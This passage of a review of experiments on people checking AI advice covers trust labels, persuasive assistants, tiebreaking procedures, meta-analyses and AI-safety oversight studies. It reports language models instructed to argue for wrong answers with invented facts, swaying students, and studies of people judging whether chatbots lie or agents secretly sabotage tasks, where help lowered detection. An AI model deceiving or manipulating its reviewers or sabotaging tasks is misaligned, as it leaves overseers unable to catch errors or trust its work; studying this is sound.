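An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it can make a reviewer more or less willing to accept suggestions in general but cannot help them tell a wrong suggestion from a right one. It can also become false, as the 96% figure did in the heart-sound trial. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the figure led participants to overestimate the AI and doubt themselves, but they could not test this because no group worked without the figure.

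A traffic light that marks each case red or green can improve people's judgement of individual cases, but only if it turns red for enough of the AI's errors. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors, and reviewers with no light catch 40 of them. With a light, they examine the red cases more carefully and catch 60% of the errors there, but accept everything marked green. They then catch 54 errors if the light turns red for 90 of them, but only 30 if it turns red for 50, which is fewer than they would catch without it. On these assumptions, the light helps only if it flags more than two-thirds of the errors.

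A light based on other AI models will miss errors that the models share. Models trained on similar data may all overlook the same rare disease, and their agreement would then turn the light green for a wrong diagnosis. The green ticks that clinicians saw at Penda Health's clinics were often wrong too.

### The same advice from a different source

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a mark of 5 out of 10 on a student's exercise. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had.

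A list beside the exercise showed which of the five answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair mark. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so a mark of 5 was three points too harsh. For the rest, only one was correct, so a 5 was three points too lenient. The table gives the average distance between the teacher's own mark and the fair one, which would be three points for a teacher who left the 5 unchanged.

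| | Colleague's mark | AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Mark too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Mark too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the suggested mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up further from the fair mark. Their distance from the fair mark was 14% larger in the raw averages and 22% larger after the researchers adjusted for differences between teachers. When the suggested mark was too lenient, the AI label made no significant difference.

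The label mattered less than these percentages may suggest. Whichever source it named, the average teacher's mark was still off by about half the original error or more, even with the correct answers listed on the page. Every teacher saw a suggested mark, so the experiment cannot show how much of the remaining error the suggestion caused.

Megalokonomou offered an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026): "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' ratings don't fit this well, because they rated the AI as less able than a human colleague even when it marked harshly, though the gap was smaller than when it marked leniently. They gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, which may have influenced the ratings.

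The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. It is uncertain whether these groups really differed from the others, but the result gives schools no reason to assume that the teachers keenest to use AI will be the best at checking its output.

Danish family doctors reacted to an AI label in the opposite way. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 doctors descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the chance of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. About half believed the result came from a dipstick, a routine urine test, and the others believed it came from an AI that predicts laboratory results.

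Both sources were said to give a positive result for 80% of patients with an infection and a negative result for 60% of patients without one. A positive result should therefore double the odds of infection (0.8/0.4), and a negative one should cut them to a third (0.2/0.6). The weights Huang and colleagues estimated imply the following for a patient with a 50% chance of infection before the result.

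| Chance of infection after | Correct answer | Doctors shown a dipstick result | Doctors shown an AI result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A positive result | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| A negative result | 25% | 23% | 35% |

Across all the cases, doctors changed their estimates 41% less when the result came from the AI. About a third hardly responded to it. Those who used it gave its positive results as much weight as a dipstick's, but still gave too little weight to its negative results.

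Huang and colleagues attribute this to training. Doctors learn that this kind of dipstick is better at ruling out an infection than confirming one, but they had no such rule for the AI. Giving them the accuracy figures did not make up for the lack of one. After a negative result from the AI, they were 15 percentage points less likely to withdraw an antibiotic they had planned to prescribe.

In the second part of the experiment, doctors saw both the AI result and the dipstick result. Some learned that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account. These doctors still treated the dipstick as new evidence, the same mistake that radiologists made with AI predictions in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. Adding a redundant positive dipstick to a positive AI result almost doubled how often they prescribed antibiotics.

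More than three-quarters of the doctors still wanted to see the dipstick result separately. Showing it makes the AI more transparent and gives doctors more to check it against, but can lead them to count the same evidence twice.

The Greek and Danish results need not conflict, because teachers compared the AI with a colleague whose judgement they did not know, while doctors compared it with a test they had used for years. People could therefore rely too little on an AI that replaces an equally accurate test they trust, even if they would find the same AI more convincing than a stranger.

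### Advice that argues back

A conversational AI can respond to a reviewer's doubts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to argue for right or wrong answers to questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, then discussed five of them with an assistant and could change their answers.

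The clearest test involved 420 students. For the first four questions, the assistant argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong answer every time. Some students learned the correct answer after each discussion and others did not. On the fifth question, the assistant always argued for the wrong answer, after the student had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Other students saw only a one-line hint that named an answer without a reason.

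| Students who switched to the wrong answer on question five | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, answers not revealed | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, answers not revealed | 19% | 16% |

These students had all started with the right answer. Jones and colleagues estimate that only about 3% would have switched by chance, so most of the switching is amplification.

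Students who never learned the correct answers did not become warier of an assistant that had misled them four times. The difference between 38% and 48% could be chance. Many people who consult an AI likewise do not know the answer and may not soon find out whether the AI was right.

Feedback protected students from an assistant that was always wrong, but it may have made them more likely to accept an error from one that had been right until then. Two-thirds of the students who had seen the assistant get four questions right gave up their own correct answer when it then made a mistake. Their trust was reasonable, but it made them more likely to accept a reliable assistant's first error than any other.

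Conversation persuaded students more often than one-line hints did, especially when the assistant was right. On the first four questions, when students disagreed with the assistant and got no feedback, conversation persuaded them 81% of the time when the assistant was right and 48% when it was wrong. Hints persuaded them 25% of the time when right and 32% when wrong. Students could apparently tell good arguments from bad ones to some extent, which they couldn't do with hints because hints contained no arguments.

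Compared with a hint, a conversation led to 56 more right answers per 100 disagreements in which the AI was right, and 16 fewer per 100 in which it was wrong. At these rates, conversation leads to more right answers overall if the AI is right in more than about 22% of disagreements. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and the balance would be different if the rare errors were much more harmful than the common ones.

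In another experiment, other participants played the adviser. People agreed with them 65% of the time, compared with 83% for a language model. On the last question, human advisers who had to argue for a wrong answer won agreement only 33% of the time, compared with 63% for the model. The model's messages were about four times as long. Someone who is used to noticing when a colleague is defending a weak position may not see the same warning signs in an AI's advice.

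These assistants were told to be as persuasive as possible and were allowed to invent facts. Most wrong advice from AI systems is unintentional, so it may be less persuasive. The students also had nothing at stake. The figures show how much a conversation can sway people but don't measure how often ordinary assistants do so.

### Collecting the two judgements separately

In all these designs, one person decides whether to believe the AI. *Beyond AI advice* tests a procedure that removes this decision. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person, who also has not seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

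The researchers simulated this by combining judgements that people had made without AI, using ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. They compared the results with those of people who had received the AI's advice on the same cases. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 4.5 percentage points on average, though the gain in one was only 0.2 points.

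The difference came from how each method resolved disagreements:

| Correct final answers when the first person and the AI disagreed | Person who saw the AI's advice | Independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. Radiologists in the PRAIM screening study did much the same when an alert prompted them to look again. Someone brought in to settle a disagreement hasn't already given an answer, so they have none to defend.

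In 100 cases, these rates give about 21 correct answers from the tiebreaker and 17 to 18 from the advised person. The tiebreaker overrides far fewer of the AI's correct answers but also catches fewer of its errors, so it is correct 37 percentage points more often than the advised person when the AI is right and 33 points less often when the AI is wrong. The tiebreaker is therefore more accurate overall if the AI is right in more than about 47% of disagreements.

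The procedure needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised person worked alone, so some of the gain may come from the extra labour. Two advised people might also have done better than one.

The procedure also depends on people who can do the task. It beat AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and roughly tied in two. It lost the other three, all of which involved detecting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right about those only 51% of the time, so the tiebreaker was little better than chance. The choice of tiebreaker also matters in more ordinary tasks. When the tiebreaker was one of the most accurate people, the procedure beat AI advice by 6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. When the tiebreaker was one of the least accurate, it did 1 to 3 points worse. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors read every case and reserve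 its best diagnosticians for breaking ties.

Separate judgements would not have helped the patients in the last block of the heart-sound trial. If the AI is always wrong and each doctor is right 80% of the time, the final answer is right only when both doctors are. If their mistakes are unrelated, that happens 64% of the time, compared with 80% for one doctor working alone.

But the hospital would have a record of how often its doctors and the AI disagreed before either could influence the other. In the earlier example, that rate would rise from 22% to 80% as the AI failed, and the hospital could see this without knowing the correct diagnoses. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy doctors to watch for such shifts. A hospital that records only what doctors decide after seeing the AI's answer has a weaker signal, because doctors who follow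 the AI's wrong answers are recorded as agreeing with it.

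## Comparisons across many tasks

Experiments so far have produced conflicting results on whether people improve on the AI that advises them. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments to estimate the average result and what it depends on. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Many tested several designs, so the pooled data contain 370 effect sizes, expressed in standard deviations (Hedges' g).

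| Person and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

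If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But a person and an AI working together usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, as a radiologist or bail judge does. In creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because it rests on only 34 effect sizes, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, according to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*

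### Who is better at the task

Part of the contrast in the last two rows follows from the definition, which requires the pair to beat whichever of the two is better alone. Advice usually helps people do better than they would alone, which is enough when people are better than the AI. In the experiments where the AI was better, advice improved people's performance by 0.74 but left them 0.54 short of the AI, so it closed a little over half the gap.

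Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a further reason: people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that kept the design and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks.

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

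The AI alone identified 73% of the birds correctly, and people using it reached 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 errors per 100 birds, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, people changed the AI's answers from right to wrong more often than the reverse. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to reject.

The −0.23 may slightly understate how well people and AI perform together. When a person and an AI are about equally good, whichever scores higher in an experiment has probably been a little lucky, and the pair is compared with that lucky score. This matters little when one is far better than the other.

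### Newer AI, and feedback

The 106 experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and few used generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers generative AI with a meta-analysis that updates itself. AI agents search for papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers.

The results were similar. People with AI did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 effect sizes, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. Better AI does not necessarily close this gap, because it also raises the score that the pair has to beat, and the pair benefits only to the extent that people accept the better advice.

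The agents may have missed or misread papers. The researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from another company, agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30. Smaller experiments also reported larger gains over people alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

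In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think the earlier meta-analysis underestimates what people can do, because most of its participants had no chance to learn when the AI was wrong. They found that only ten of its 74 papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. A typical participant did 30 cases in one session.

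Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (+0.30), although that estimate comes from 24 effect sizes and is compatible with no gain. None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so the tasks with feedback may have differed in other ways.

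Even if feedback helps, many reviewers cannot get it. A judge never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released, and a radiologist may not learn for years whether a finding was wrongly dismissed. The experiments without feedback may therefore be the better guide to those jobs. Feedback also carries a risk when the AI is usually right. The students who had seen an assistant answer four questions correctly were the most likely to accept its first mistake.

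### Opportunity and risk

These meta-analyses pool the cases where the AI was right with those where it was wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. Most items were of the kind that people supervising AI systems have to judge, such as whether a plan written by an AI was dangerous, whether a chatbot was lying or whether an agent was secretly sabotaging its task. Others tested factual knowledge or reasoning.

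Three people judged each item without help, and the most common answer counted as theirs. They were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. Shi and colleagues then defined two quantities:

- The opportunity is the share of all items that people get right and the AI gets wrong. It was 12.7%.
- The risk is the share that people get wrong and the AI gets right. It was 15.5%.

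Someone who always knew which answer to use would score 78.0%, which is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, and also people's accuracy plus the risk. Choosing between the answers can therefore improve on the more accurate of people and the AI by at most the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12.7 percentage points. If people and the AI failed on exactly the same items, the opportunity and the risk would both be zero, and a second opinion would not help, however accurate it was.

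A second AI was less useful than a person in this respect because the two models shared more mistakes with each other than either shared with people. On the items that Shi and colleagues set aside for testing, a perfect choice between Sonnet's answers and those of Google's Gemini would have scored 74.9%, compared with 78% to 79% for a perfect choice between either model's answers and people's.

### How an average hides amplification

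Shi and colleagues also collected judgements from people with two kinds of help. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Overall accuracy barely changed from 62.5%, at 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions.

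Those averages conceal large changes in opposite directions. On items that Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without help to 20.6% with its candidate answers. On items that Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the smaller questions. For every 1,000 items, the reported rates imply these numbers of right answers:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong (347 items) | 127 | 71 |
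| Sonnet right (653 items) | 498 | 546 |
| Total with candidate answers | 625 | 617 |
| Gemini wrong (366 items) | 132 | 80 |
| Gemini right (634 items) | 493 | 565 |
| Total with smaller questions | 625 | 645 |

The smaller questions slightly raised people's total score. But Gemini answered 634 questions correctly by itself, so people checking it are needed only for the other 366, and on those, people with help gave about 40% fewer right answers than people without it. In the part of the test about detailed plans, people recognised 89.7% of dangerous plans without help, 81.2% with candidate answers and 84.9% with smaller questions, though help made them better at recognising safe plans.

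This looks like amplification, but the evidence is weaker than that from a randomised trial. Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of judgements in separate studies and cannot show that they assigned people to the studies at random. They also classified items by the answer each model gave on its own, which was not always the answer people saw. On two of the eight sets of items, the models could search the web when working alone but not when helping people. One of those sets had 300 factual questions, and accuracy on it fell by 26 points with the candidate answers. Without that set, the candidate answers would have raised the overall average slightly.

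Taking the majority vote of three people can also exaggerate a change in accuracy. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of being right about a two-option item without help and a 30% chance with it. If they err independently, the majority will be right 35% of the time without help and 22% with it, so a ten-point fall becomes a fall of nearly 14 points. One person working alone might therefore lose less accuracy than these figures suggest.

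### Several answers to choose from

People shown several AI answers can still fail to pick the right one, even though seeing alternatives should, in principle, remind them that the AI's top answer may be wrong. Shi and colleagues put the candidates in random order and hid how confident the model was in each. When the model's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time when judging whether a chatbot had lied, and 16% of the time when judging which of two replies a person had preferred. Picking at random would have succeeded at least a third of the time. The order cannot explain this, so perhaps the model gave better arguments for its top answer.

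Designing a system to share the task with people did not guarantee that they thought for themselves either. On questions about different cultures, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers in advance. In 86.5% of sessions it filled in all of them, and the person was only asked to approve them.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found a similar asymmetry in May 2026. It showed people the two likeliest answers from GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, on the items where the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance. People got only 28% of these items right without help, so bad advice had little room to lower their accuracy.

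The May study also tested splitting tasks into smaller questions, but the method failed completely on conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Given a conversation about gardening, for example, the model produced questions about gardening but never about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, which was what the task was meant to determine.

### Dividing cases between person and AI

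If advice leads people to repeat the AI's mistakes, an organisation could let the AI decide some cases alone and give the others to people. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky work out when this is better than advising people on every case. Agarwal and Moehring also ran the experiment in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average accuracy.

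The method needs one curve, which shows how often people decide correctly when the AI tells them that a statement has probability x of being true. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide alone where the curve lies below that value, and a person should decide where it lies above.

To measure the curve, the researchers showed 1,501 Americans statements based on Wikipedia, along with GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each was true, and asked them to judge whether the statements were true. Participants could look things up and earned a bonus for each right answer. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that, for example, 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

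When the AI's estimate was 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When its estimate was below about 33% or above about 69%, people did worse than the AI, even though they could see the estimate. The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide those statements and leave the rest to people. A second experiment, with 2,000 new participants, tested this prediction.

| Who decided | Accuracy |
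|---|---|
| People without the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
| People with the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| AI alone (calculated) | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimate | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI scored higher than either the AI alone or people with its advice. Once the AI had decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no detectable difference. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best statistical combination of people's estimates and the AI's would have scored 75.3%, so the simple division came close to the best achievable score. It also cut the time people spent, averaged over all statements, from 45 seconds to 20.

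Where a person has to make every decision, AI advice was still better than none. Showing the AI's estimate as one of three levels, like a traffic light, worked as well as showing the exact percentage.

### Less effort when the AI looks confident

People spent about 40% less time on a statement, and looked things up less often, when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was 50%. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this drop in effort reduced accuracy only modestly.

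The larger problem was that people gave too much weight to their own information, though they gave roughly the right weight to the AI's estimate. Of the statements they rated as certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Telling such people to be more sceptical of the AI would make their decisions worse.

These results depend on the AI's confidence estimates being accurate. If they drifted until the AI was right only 60% of the time when it stated 95% confidence, people would put the least effort into the cases that needed it most. Letting the AI decide those cases alone would be worse, because nobody would look at them.

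### Why dividing cases often gains nothing

Shi and colleagues also tried to divide cases, with much less success. They tested 260 combinations of item sets, confidence measures, ways of adjusting those measures, and pairings of people with models. Even when they chose the best-performing rule for each combination after seeing the results, the average was 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

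The figures for Sonnet show the difficulty. Of every 1,000 items, people and the model were both right on 498 and both wrong on 220, so it made no difference who decided those. A rule for dividing cases between them had to distinguish the 127 items that only people got right from the 155 that only the model got right. Compared with leaving every item to the model, a rule that sent people 60% of the 127 and half of the 155 would gain 76 right answers and lose 78.

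The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Gemini the figure was 68%. In the May study, the model's confidence on the deception tasks did not help at all in telling right answers from wrong ones. Dividing cases on those tasks raised the AI's score of 68.9% by 0.4 points, and the study was far too small to distinguish that gain from zero.

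One advantage of the fact-checking experiment was that its designers set their thresholds using tens of thousands of judgements on the same kind of statement they later tested. Shi and colleagues learned their thresholds from a mixture of tasks and applied some of them to tasks outside that mixture. A screening programme that reads the same kind of mammogram every day is closer to the fact-checking experiment, while a person supervising a general-purpose AI agent is closer to the situation Shi and colleagues studied.

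The gain in fact-checking was also only 1.6 points over the AI alone, and it may not last. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best policy would send people far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and would be barely more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

Dividing cases by confidence also leaves the AI's confident mistakes uncorrected, as Shi and colleagues point out. Having people judge a random sample of the confident cases, without seeing the AI's answer, would at least show whether those mistakes were becoming more common.
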